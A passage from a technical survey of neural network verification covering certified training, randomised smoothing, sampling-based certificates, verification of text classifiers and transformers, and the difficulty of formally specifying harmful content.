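Interval bounds also become tighter as a network is trained with them. In the example with the weight c, the true minimum of the margin at ε = 0.25 is 0.1 for every c between 0 and 1, while the interval bound is 0.1 − 0.5c, so the gap shrinks as training lowers c. Melis and colleagues cite work that found this effect in real networks trained with interval bounds, but not in networks trained with other bounds.

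Some evidence suggests that looser bounds are not always better for training. CROWN-IBP trains with the faster variant of CROWN, which takes its intermediate bounds from intervals. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned it carefully for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it reached 76.3 per cent ordinary accuracy and 60.9 per cent certified accuracy. Their best comparable interval-trained network reached 69.2 and 56.0 per cent.

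### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table gives ordinary and certified accuracy in per cent. The first three rows come from Kaulen and colleagues and the last three from Melis and colleagues, who took the SortNet and CC-DIST figures from the original papers. CC-DIST also uses a teacher network, but it trains the student to match the teacher's internal features.

| Method | Ordinary, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
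|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 69.2 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 35.4 |
| SABR | 80.2 | 64.4 | 54.9 | 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 35.3 |
| CC-DIST | 81.6 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 35.5 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |

At 2/255, training that combines adversarial attacks with interval bounds has raised certified accuracy by about nine points. The standard 2/255 network that Ladner and colleagues tested did better than every row on both measures.

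At radius 8/255, the newest method is only half a point ahead of well-tuned interval training, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. SortNet does much better at 8/255, but it is not a ReLU network. Its neurons compute ℓ∞ distances, so its outputs cannot change faster than its inputs. It is much less competitive at the smaller radius.

Certified training greatly lowers ordinary accuracy. AD-CERT's teacher for 2/255 classified 88.7 per cent of the unaltered images correctly, and its student 79.2 per cent. At 8/255 the figures were 73.6 and 53.7 per cent, a loss of about 20 points. The full loss is probably greater, because adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy too.

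At 8/255, a better verifier could raise this network's certified accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. A strong attack failed on 36.7 per cent of test images, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 35.8 per cent. No sound verifier can certify an image that an attack has already broken, so any larger gain requires a better network.

The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues chose training settings by their results on the test images, a common practice in the field that they call clearly problematic. When they chose the settings on separate images at 2/255, every method did worse. Differences in tuning can also look like differences between methods. In an earlier benchmark, CROWN-IBP had 67.6 per cent ordinary and 57.1 per cent certified accuracy at 2/255, far below what the new search found for it after training 300 networks for each method and radius.

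Verification can take longer than training. Melis and colleagues needed about 7 hours to train their 2/255 network and 3 days to certify it.

### The same training with a different seed

A number called the seed fixes a network's random starting weights and the random order in which training processes the data. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their seeds. All had an accuracy of about 99.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. At ε = 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54 per cent of 100 test images, but the standard deviation was 28.9 points, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart.

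Le and Cao compare this with 11 papers that report gains in certified robustness. None gives a confidence interval, and the largest gain is 9.85 points. They argue that many such gains are unconvincing because they are smaller than the variation between seeds.

This argument does not apply well to certified training, because Le and Cao's networks had only ordinary training. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues trained three networks with each of three methods. The standard deviations in certified accuracy were 0.15 points for AD-CERT, 0.32 for CC-DIST and 0.90 for MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues found variation of at most 0.5 points in their three-seed tests, and treat only larger differences as significant. AD-CERT's lead over intervals at 8/255 is not significant by that standard.

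The choice of ε also magnifies the variation in Le and Cao's experiment. The average share of certified images fell from 82 per cent at ε = 0.006 to 22 per cent at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 29 points therefore corresponds to networks whose safe radii differ by only about 0.001. The test radius falls in a range where that small difference changes the result for many images.

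The finding still matters for anyone verifying an ordinary network, because a certified accuracy published for one seed is a poor guide to a network trained with another. The engineer has to verify the actual network. Training several networks and keeping the most certifiable one may help. On the digit classifiers, results on one half of the test images predicted results on the other half, with correlations of at least 0.97. On a second dataset, pictures of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31, but each half had only 50 images, so chance could explain much of the weaker correlation.

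### Certifying a majority vote

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers. It adds Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. This procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the original network is its base classifier.

The guarantee relies on a small change to the input moving the whole cloud of noisy copies only a little. Suppose the base classifier returns A on a share p of the cloud around x, with p above one half, and an attacker then moves the input by a Euclidean distance r. To prove the guarantee, we need to know how small the share of A can become for any such base classifier.

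Let s be the position of a noisy copy along the attacker's direction, measured from x. The move changes the probability density at that copy by the factor

e^((2rs − r²)/(2σ²))

This factor grows with s and depends on nothing else. The worst base classifier therefore returns A exactly where s is small, since those copies become rarer after the move. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's direction, at some position t. Write Φ(v) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below v. For the share of A to be p before the move,

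Φ(t/σ) = p, so t = σΦ⁻¹(p)

After the move, the centre of the cloud is at s = r, and the share of A is

Φ((t − r)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This is above one half as long as r is smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. The smoothed classifier returns A at every point within Euclidean distance 0.64 of x. The same radius is valid with more than two classes, because A still has more than half of the votes.

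The exact value of p is unknown, so the program estimates it by sampling. If 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label A, then p is at least 0.90 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the certified radius is 0.64. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the risk that an unlucky sample made this bound too high, not the fraction of points in the ball that may fail. If the bound is correct, no point in the ball fails, but if it is too high, the certificate may be false. Among 1,000 images certified this way, the expected number of false certificates is at most about one.

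More samples increase the radius only slowly. Even if 100,000 copies all get the label A, the lower bound on p at this confidence is 0.99993, which gives R = 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Stronger noise allows a larger radius, but it also hides more of the image, so accuracy falls.

The method needs no access to the weights and works for any architecture, so researchers have also adapted it to language models. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. In the running example with σ = 0.2, the base network labels the point (0.22, 0.22) as A with a margin of 0.04. Fewer than half of the noisy copies of that point get the label A, so the smoothed classifier returns B. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to run the network many times for every input, use the majority vote as the output, and accept a small chance that the sampled vote differs from the true majority.

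Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the exact radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and reached a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71 per cent at the same radius. They used a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. ImageNet's images are much larger than CIFAR-10's, but these percentages can't be compared with the CIFAR-10 figures above because the regions are different.

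### The trouble with ℓ∞ balls

A Euclidean radius of 0.5 is small for an attacker who changes the whole image. An ImageNet picture usually enters a network as 150,528 numbers. If the attacker changes all of them equally, each can move by only 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.0013. That is about a third of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

The corners of an ℓ∞ ball with radius ε in d dimensions lie at a Euclidean distance of ε√d from the centre. A Euclidean certificate of radius R therefore covers only an ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√d. In the running example with σ = 0.2, the base network labels about 92.7 per cent of the noisy copies of (0.5, 0.5) as A. This gives a Euclidean radius of 0.29 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.21. The base network's own label stays the same up to a radius of 0.30 in both norms.

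The loss is modest with two inputs but grows with the size of the image. The table shows the share p needed to cover the usual ℓ∞ balls when σ = 0.5.

| Image | ℓ∞ radius | Euclidean radius needed | Share p needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3,072 values | 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 3,072 values | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.9997 |
| ImageNet, 150,528 values | 8/255 | 12.2 | out of reach |

Covering the last ball with 100,000 samples would require σ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel. Noise that strong would leave almost nothing of the photograph visible.

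A more careful calculation would not remove the loss in general, because the smoothed classifier's ℓ∞ radius is exactly R/√d when the base classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the diagonal of the ball. In 2020, Blum and colleagues examined other kinds of noise and proved that any noise that gives ℓ∞ robustness for every base classifier needs a standard deviation that grows like ε√d in nearly all pixels.

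### Sampling without smoothing

Other statistical methods keep the original network and draw random points from the input region. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses such samples to estimate the range of every hidden neuron. It then computes linear bounds as CROWN does, but replaces l and u with the sampled ranges, which are narrower and so tighten the relaxation. With at least 99 per cent confidence, the method certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as those from worst-case verifiers.

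The basic guarantee comes from an old result by Wilks on tolerance limits. If one draws n random points and records the smallest value, the probability that more than a fraction q of all points have smaller values is (1 − q)^n. With about 4,600 samples, one can be 99 per cent confident that at most one point in 1,000 has a value below the recorded minimum. The guarantee does not limit how far below the minimum those values can be, so Marzari and colleagues also estimate that distance using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes.

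In high dimensions, estimates from random samples can fall far short of the true range. Take a neuron that adds 784 pixels with weights of 1 or −1, where each pixel can change by up to ε. The neuron's value can change by up to 784ε in either direction. In 10,000 random samples, the largest change would typically be about 62ε, because most of the pixel changes cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can reach the full 784ε directly. The larger certified radii are therefore weak evidence of robustness against an attacker.

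Conformal prediction gives another guarantee about random points. The program first estimates a set that should contain the network's outputs. It then draws fresh samples, measures how far each output falls outside the set, and enlarges the set to contain most of them. With 999 samples, enlarging the set to contain 990 of the outputs ensures that the output for another random sample falls inside with a probability of at least 99 per cent. NNV's probabilistic mode uses conformal prediction and, according to the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, scales better to large networks and inputs than NNV's exact and approximate set propagation.

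### What each certificate guarantees

The percentages below are examples, and the user can choose stricter ones at the cost of more samples.

| Method | Points covered | Classifier covered | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic proof | every point in the region | the network given to the verifier | a bug or rounding error in the verifier |
| Certified training alone | none | none | the network may still be unprovable or not robust |
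| Certified training, then a proof | every point in the region | the retrained network | a bug or rounding error in the verifier |
| Randomised smoothing | every point within a Euclidean distance R | the majority vote over noisy copies | 0.1% chance that sampling overestimated p |
| Tolerance limits | all but 0.1% of random points | the original network | 1% chance that more points violate the limit |
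| Conformal prediction | one further random point | the original network | 1% chance that the point falls outside the set |
| An attack that finds nothing | only the points tried | the original network | a counterexample elsewhere in the region |

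## Carrying verification over to text and transformers

The certificates discussed so far cover regions of numerical inputs. For an image classifier, every point in such a region is a picture, or very close to one that a computer can store. A language model instead splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. The remaining layers compute with these numbers, so a verifier can bound their outputs as before. The hard part is finding a region of numbers that corresponds to a meaningful set of texts.

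Suppose the running example classifies one-word texts, with "film" at (0.2, 0.7) and "movie" at (0.8, 0.4). The margins are 0.5 and 0.4, so both words get the label A. The midpoint between two shades of grey is another shade of grey, but no word has the embedding (0.5, 0.55), halfway between "film" and "movie", so no user can enter it.

A verifier may return a point in embedding space as a counterexample even though it matches no word. The nearest word may be far away and mean something else, whereas rounding a pixel to a stored level hardly changes a picture.

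Researchers have tried three kinds of region: sets of allowed word substitutions, balls around an embedding, and hyper-rectangles around the embeddings of paraphrases.

### Lists of allowed substitutions

An engineer can define the property on the text itself by listing acceptable substitutes for each word and requiring that no combination of them changes the label. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) verified text classifiers in this way. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) did the same, and also allowed substitutions of single characters.

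If a sentence has 20 words with five substitutes each, the property covers 6^20 sentences, or about 3.7 × 10^15. Checking a million of them per second would take 116 years. Jia and colleagues instead take the lowest and highest value of every embedding coordinate over the six possible words at each position. This requires only 120 embeddings, and interval bound propagation then carries the resulting intervals through the network to bound its output.

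In the one-word example, "film" and "movie" give a box with x1 between 0.2 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.4 and 0.7. Interval bounds on this box give h1 ≥ 0.6 and h2 ≤ 0.4, so the margin is at least −0.2. The verifier therefore can't decide whether the property holds, even though both words get the right label. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues start from a tighter region, a simplex, which contains only weighted averages of the allowed inputs. Here the simplex is the line segment from "film" to "movie". A weighted sum reaches its lowest and highest values at the ends of a segment, so the verifier can compute the first layer for the two words and take the range of the results. This gives h1 ≥ 0.9 and h2 ≤ 0.4, so the margin is at least 0.1, which proves the property.

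People can read a substitution list, which is its main advantage. A proof covers every sentence the list allows, and a user could type any of them. But the substitutions have to preserve the correct label, and whether they do depends on the task. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues point out in *NLP Verification* (2024) that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another. A substitution list also omits sentences with a different structure. Later work added other edits. In 2020, Welbl and colleagues verified that a model does not become more confident when words are deleted. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues let users define their own string edits for recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. They saved time by reusing the computation for sentences that begin the same way.

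Even with certified training, intervals have worked mainly for shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for them on BERT, a widely used transformer.

### Balls around an embedding

It is simpler to copy the image property directly and have the verifier check an ε-ball around the embedding of a word or a whole sentence. Researchers have verified recurrent networks and transformers this way without writing substitution lists.

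But the ball may contain no other text. In the example, "movie" is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.6 from "film". If these were the only words in the language, a proof for "film" at ε = 0.5 would cover no text except "film" itself, which we could check by running the network once. With ε = 0.6 the ball contains "movie", but it also contains many vectors that don't correspond to any word. Flinkow and colleagues raise the same concern about sentence embeddings.

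A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and the distances between them vary. The same radius may include an unrelated word near one token and miss an obvious synonym of another. The largest radius a verifier can prove is still useful for comparing verifiers on the same model, but it doesn't indicate how many sentences the proof covers.

### Hyper-rectangles around paraphrases

Examples determine the shape of the third kind of region. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a Python library that turns text datasets into queries for the verifiers ERAN and Marabou. The longer study by Casadio and colleagues builds on it and describes the construction in detail.

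Building the region starts with one sentence, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?". A program alters it by deleting or repeating a word, swapping neighbouring words, changing the tense or number of a verb, or adding "not". It also imitates typing errors, such as "robt" for "robot", and a language model can rephrase the whole sentence. An encoder called Sentence-BERT then turns each version into a vector. The region is the smallest hyper-rectangle, aligned with the coordinate axes, that contains all these vectors. Its sides run from the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate. The program first rotates the axes to match the directions in which the sentences vary most, which makes the hyper-rectangle smaller.

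The running example shows the advantage of a hyper-rectangle over a ball. Suppose a sentence has the embedding (0.5, 0.5) and two paraphrases are at (0.9, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4). A ball around the original needs ε = 0.4 to contain both, and at that radius the property fails, for example at (0.1, 0.1), which is far from all three sentences. The hyper-rectangle covers only x1 from 0.4 to 0.9 and x2 from 0.4 to 0.6, and the property holds throughout it with a margin of at least 0.4.

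With more dimensions, most of the hyper-rectangle is far from the sentences that define it. An original sentence and six altered versions give seven points in the 30-dimensional space used in these experiments. Seven points span at most six dimensions, so their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them, has no volume in that space. The hyper-rectangle extends in all 30 dimensions and has about a billion corners.

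Casadio and colleagues rule out convex hulls because constructing them takes too long in so many dimensions. A solver could avoid the construction by describing each point as a weighted average of the seven vectors. But the hull has no volume, so it would contain hardly any new sentences. The hyper-rectangle has extra space that lets it cover sentences nobody listed, though it can also contain counterexamples that correspond to no text.

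### Measuring the embedding gap

The embedding gap is the mismatch between a verified region of vectors and the texts it is meant to represent. Most vectors in the region don't correspond to any sentence, and some sentences that belong in the region may fall outside it. The encoder can also map a sentence with a different meaning into the region.

Casadio and colleagues measure the gap with two percentages. Verifiability is the share of regions that a verifier proves. Generalisability is the share of newly generated sentences, similar in meaning to the originals, whose embeddings fall inside at least one region. One of their two datasets, R-U-A-Robot, contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, along with other sentences. The other contains medical and non-medical queries. The classifiers had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 94 per cent accuracy on test sentences.

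The table gives their results for ordinarily trained networks. ERAN is an incomplete verifier based on set propagation, whereas Marabou is complete. A dash means the comparison did not include that verifier.

| Dataset | Region | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Balls, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | – | 2.0% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Balls, ε = 0.05 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 38.5% |
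| R-U-A-Robot | Hyper-rectangles, word edits | 1.8% | 11.7% | 47.7% |
| R-U-A-Robot | One region for the whole class | 0.0% | – | 50.9% |
| Medical | Balls, ε = 0.005 | 97.9% | – | 0.1% |
| Medical | Balls, ε = 0.05 | 5.0% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical | Hyper-rectangles, rephrasings | 50.1% | 61.6% | 28.7% |
| Medical | One region for the whole class | 0.0% | – | 37.1% |

Reporting only the share proved makes the small balls look excellent. On the medical data, ERAN proved 97.9 per cent of them, but they contained only 10 of the 11,209 new sentences. The region for a whole class is a single hyper-rectangle around all the relevant training sentences, shrunk to exclude the others. It contains many more sentences than the balls do, but is impossible to prove. Even with the class split into 50 to 250 clusters, ERAN proved at most about 4 per cent of the resulting regions.

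Hyper-rectangles around altered sentences offer a better compromise. On R-U-A-Robot, their average volume is about 1.3 times that of the balls with ε = 0.05, but Marabou verified more than six times as many of them, and they contained more of the new sentences, so their shape must matter as well as their size. The medical result supports this, since the hyper-rectangles there were about 200 times as large on average and still easier to verify, although a few very large ones could account for much of that average.

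The generalisability figures are probably too favourable. The same kinds of program produced the new sentences and defined the hyper-rectangles. On R-U-A-Robot, six of the 11 kinds of edit in the test were also used to build the hyper-rectangles, so the test is weak evidence of how people would rephrase the question. The figures also count every hyper-rectangle, including those that were not proved. Marabou proved only 11.7 per cent of the R-U-A-Robot hyper-rectangles, so the share of new sentences inside a proved one may be far below 47.7 per cent.

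Training can raise the share of hyper-rectangles proved robust. Casadio and colleagues adapted adversarial training so that the attack searches within each hyper-rectangle, using a different step size for each coordinate because the sides differ in length. They report that this worked better than adding the altered sentences to the training data or training on ordinary balls, and that it did not reduce generalisability.

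A region that contains many sentences can still include some that differ in meaning from the original. One original in R-U-A-Robot is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" The language model Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding of this rephrasing lies in the verified region, the proof guarantees that the network will label it wrongly. This is the textual version of an invariance-based adversarial example. Casadio and colleagues call it an embedding error and recommend reporting how often it occurs.

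Simple edits can also change what the classifier should do. Adding "not" to "are you a chatbot?" still leaves a question about the chatbot's identity. But changing "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee" could change the correct classification, so the study did not use negation on the medical data.

### The safeNLP benchmark

The competition benchmark safeNLP comes from this work. Ladner and colleagues describe it as the first commonly available benchmark for verifying text classifiers. Most earlier studies used film reviews or other data with no obvious connection to safety. Of the datasets that Casadio and colleagues list, only one, a collection of toxic comments, was safety-critical.

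safeNLP has two networks, one for each dataset. Each takes a 30-dimensional version of a Sentence-BERT embedding, passes it through one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and returns scores for two classes. That makes about 4,200 parameters, a third as many as in an ACAS Xu network. Adversarial training on the hyper-rectangles prepared the networks for verification. The benchmark consists of 1,080 randomly selected queries, with 20 seconds for each. Every query asks whether the network assigns the positive class throughout one hyper-rectangle.

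In R-U-A-Robot, "positive" means that a chatbot should disclose that it is not human, partly because recent EU legislation requires chatbots to do so when asked. Of the dataset's 6,800 sentences, 680 are ambiguous, and the designers put these in the positive class as a precaution. In the medical data, "positive" only means that the query is medical. The original dataset also grades the risk of each query, but the designers merged the grades because there were too few serious and critical examples. A proof therefore covers whether the network recognises a medical question, not whether the chatbot answers it well.

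The proof also leaves out Sentence-BERT, which encodes each sentence as a vector before the classifier labels it. It shows that the classifier will give the positive label to any sentence whose embedding falls in the hyper-rectangle, but not whether a particular sentence's embedding does. A one-letter typo may move the embedding outside that region, where the proof guarantees nothing.

You can check whether the proof covers a given sentence by encoding it and comparing 30 numbers with their bounds. But once the sentence is encoded, running the classifier takes almost no time and gives the label directly. Testing the whole system also gives the labels for the paraphrases used to build the region, without any proof. The proof is useful only for sentences that nobody has tried yet, and nobody can list the ones it covers because the encoder can't be run backwards.

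*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the encoder out of its proofs about classifiers of harmful prompts, because bounds become too loose in a deep transformer. To include the encoder, a verifier has to bound attention.

### Why attention is hard to bound

Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. For every token, an attention layer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value, each a weighted sum of the token's current numbers. To decide how much token i should draw on token j, it multiplies the query of i by the key of j, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the products. The softmax function turns these scores s1, s2, … into positive weights that add up to 1:

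weight of token j = e^(sj) / (e^(s1) + e^(s2) + …)

The output for token i is the average of all the value vectors with these weights.

When the input can vary, the query and the key are both uncertain, so each attention score contains products of two uncertain quantities. Suppose a token is a single number x between −1 and 1, and its query and key both equal x. Their product is x², which lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats the query and key as independent, so it gives a range from −1 to 1.

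Linear bounds have trouble with products too. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, then (q + 1)(k + 1) cannot be negative, so

qk ≥ −q − k − 1

At q = k = 0 this bound is −1, although the product is 0. Splitting the range tightens the bounds, but the product remains curved on every piece, whereas a ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split. The completeness proof for ReLU networks relies on linear arithmetic, so it does not carry over to attention. Softmax also adds exponentials and a division. α,β-CROWN can also split these nonlinear functions, using a component called GenBaB.

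Softmax causes a further loss of precision when a verifier keeps a separate interval for each weight, because this ignores that the weights must sum to 1. If two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens' values are 1, the weighted average is also 1, whatever the scores. But the verifier allows both weights to be 0.12 or both to be 0.88, so it bounds the output between 0.24 and 1.76. The next layer starts with this range, and multiplying its queries by its keys increases the error again.

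The number of products grows with the length of the text. Each attention head is one copy of this computation, and a layer usually has several heads. With 20 tokens, each head has 400 scores. Most transformers also contain layer normalisation, which divides each token's numbers by their standard deviation, another uncertain quantity.

### Transformers verified so far

Shi and colleagues published a verifier for transformers with attention in 2020. It uses linear bounds to show that the correct label keeps a higher probability than every other label as word embeddings vary within an ε-ball. They tested it on models with about a million parameters that classify film and business reviews.

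DeepT, from Bonaert and colleagues in 2021, replaces these bounds with an extended zonotope. An ordinary zonotope limits each noise term separately, while DeepT can also limit a group of them jointly, which lets it represent a Euclidean ball exactly. According to Casadio and colleagues, DeepT certified larger radii than Shi and colleagues' method and could handle much larger networks, although they list the network size for both methods as about a million parameters, to the nearest power of ten. The certified region was still a ball around embeddings, so a larger radius does not necessarily cover more sentences.

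Vision transformers avoid the embedding gap because their inputs are pixels. They cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. The competition's vision transformer benchmark contains two models, and Ladner and colleagues report that its designers deliberately made them small.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size in pixels | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
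| Patches in a CIFAR-10 image | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 59.8% | 62.2% |

The networks have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and the designers replaced layer normalisation with a form that divides by fixed numbers once training ends. Each of the 200 queries allows every pixel to change by 1/255, a single brightness level, and has a limit of 100 seconds. Researchers still use networks and a radius this small to challenge the best verifiers, which indicates how hard attention is to verify. The road-scene benchmark also includes vision transformers, but with only five inputs.

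Researchers have applied randomised smoothing to larger language models. For text, smoothing typically replaces words at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. Casadio and colleagues list smoothing results for transformers with hundreds of millions of parameters, and a 2023 result for a model with on the order of a billion. Those methods used between 5,000 and about 30,000 samples per certificate.

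The random replacements can reduce accuracy considerably. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, an earlier smoothing method, SAFER, gained some robustness but lowered ordinary accuracy from 96 to 82 per cent because its replacements connected many unrelated words. The paper's method reached a certified accuracy of 76 per cent on film reviews and 91 per cent on Yelp reviews, each about 7 points higher than the next best method. The certificates are probabilistic and cover word substitutions.

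In Casadio and colleagues' survey, the largest text models verified deterministically from word embeddings to final label are the transformers of Shi and colleagues and of DeepT, with about a million parameters. BERT has roughly a hundred times as many. The proofs show that a review keeps its label while its embeddings move within a small ball, and none of these models generates text. Larger models may have been verified since the survey. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen that works towards a set representation for verifying large GPT models.

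## Why a class of harmful content is hard to specify

A verifier that could bound every layer of a large language model would still need a property to check. Kezins and colleagues argue that harmful behaviour has no natural specification in a space of texts, and that ε-balls are meaningless there. They give several separate arguments, some stronger than others.

### From one label to a rule

Local robustness borrows its label from one input that a person has already labelled. A harm property for a filter would read:

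for all texts x, if x is harmful, the filter flags x

This property has no such example to use. Its precondition includes the phrase "is harmful", which someone has to translate into numerical constraints before a verifier can run.

The requirement "recognise every dog" is just as hard to specify, which is why researchers settled for local robustness on images. Local robustness helps less with harmful text, because a filter's users can word a request however they like.

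Cordeiro and colleagues divide verification properties into three categories. Geometric properties, such as local robustness, refer only to distances. Hyper-properties must hold for any input, not just those near the data. Domain-specific properties depend on what the data mean, and usually take the form of permitted intervals, as in ACAS Xu. Harm also depends on meaning, but no known interval of any measured quantity separates harmful texts from harmless ones.

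A few kinds of harmful content have an exact rule. For example, an engineer can fully specify that a filter must block every message containing a password from a stored list. But a user can easily evade this rule by putting spaces between the characters.

### Small changes of wording

Without a rule that defines harmful content, an engineer might still try to verify the network's behaviour on texts near each known harmful one. This requires a distance measure under which nearby texts have similar meanings.

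The number of word edits between two sentences does not measure how close they are in meaning. "Take these tablets together" and "do not take these tablets together" differ by two inserted words and give opposite advice. "Swallow both pills at once" gives much the same advice as the first sentence but shares no words with it, so it is five edits away (four replacements and one insertion). Any ball around the first sentence that contains the paraphrase therefore also contains the negation. A ball of radius five edits around a four-word sentence contains every sentence of up to five words.

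This example rules out only one distance measure. A list of approved substitutions can leave out "not", but someone has to check every entry. A learned embedding may well place the paraphrase closer than the negation, but whether it does so reliably has to be tested. An engineer who relies on the embedding makes the encoder part of the definition of harm, and the embedding gap then adds its own errors.

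### A classifier as the rule

One could also let a trained network decide which texts are harmful. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls such a network a specification network. It is trained for a task such as perception or anomaly detection, then used in place of a property that nobody can write as a formula. For example, one might verify that a driving network brakes whenever the specification network detects a stop sign.

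For harm, let C be the specification network and G the filter under test:

for all texts x, if C classifies x as harmful, G flags x

Both parts are now networks, so a verifier can in principle check the property. A proof would show that G flags every text that C classifies as harmful, but it would not cover harmful texts that C misses. If C classified every text as harmless, the precondition would never hold and every filter would pass. A copy of C would also pass as G, however bad C was.

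The user therefore has to trust C and the people who trained it. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* suggests that regulators, or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could supply specification networks. A public network that many people have tested would probably be better than one a company trained for its own product. But its mistakes would affect the certification of every filter checked against it, and it could have adversarial examples, as other networks do.

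In some fields, an existing algorithm can supply the specification. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) concerns networks that set the quality of streamed video or control congestion on the internet. Its program, SpecTRA, records the behaviour of algorithms that experts trust, groups similar observations and turns the common behaviour into specifications. These revealed previously unknown weaknesses in the networks tested. *AutoSpec* (2024) also generates specifications automatically, and reports better results with them than with expert-written ones across four domains. There is no trusted algorithm for recognising harm. The nearest equivalent is a panel of human judges, who can rule only on the texts they see and will disagree about some of them.

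### Who asks, and what happens next

The text alone does not determine which of the two sentences about tablets is harmful. The first is harmful if the drugs interact badly, and the second is harmful if they only work in combination.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) raise the same problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the world, so they conclude that a robust formal definition would need a very detailed model of the world. They distinguish specifications that relate inputs to outputs from those that relate inputs to outcomes. The verifiers described so far check only input-output specifications.

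Suppose a text is harmful in one set of circumstances and harmless in another. A classifier whose only input is the text gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. More training data cannot change this. The developer could add the circumstances to the input, but a user can lie about being a nurse. Alternatively, the developer could block every text that would be harmful in any plausible circumstances. That rule depends only on the text, but it refuses many legitimate requests, and somebody still has to decide which circumstances are plausible.

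Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying this would require reliably extracting beliefs from a network, which they consider difficult. They also point out that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Vagueness is probably the easiest of these problems to handle, because a specification can count disputed cases as harmful, much as the designers of safeNLP put ambiguous questions in the positive class.

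Another option is a measurable proxy, which might track people's judgements well in ordinary use. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the two can diverge once something optimises against the proxy, a phenomenon known as Goodhart's law. The optimiser may be a user who keeps rewording a request until it gets through a filter.

### Undecidability is a separate obstacle

Some critics argue that verifying AI safety is impossible in principle, citing Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute rather than of their code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

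No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever prints a certain sentence. If one could, we could use it to decide whether any program P finishes. We could suppress P's own output and add a final instruction to print the sentence, so that the new program prints it if and only if P finishes. Deciding whether any given program finishes is the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

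The undecidability argument requires arbitrary programs, including ones that run forever. A text classifier with fixed weights always finishes. If it accepts at most 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it has about 10^94 possible inputs. Any property of its answers is therefore decidable by running them all, although this is infeasible in practice. For ReLU networks with real-valued inputs, properties built from linear constraints are still decidable, because they translate into linear real arithmetic. Wurm uses a theorem that Sontag proved in 1985 to bound how hard these properties are to decide. They lie in the polynomial hierarchy if the weights and the number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists" are fixed.

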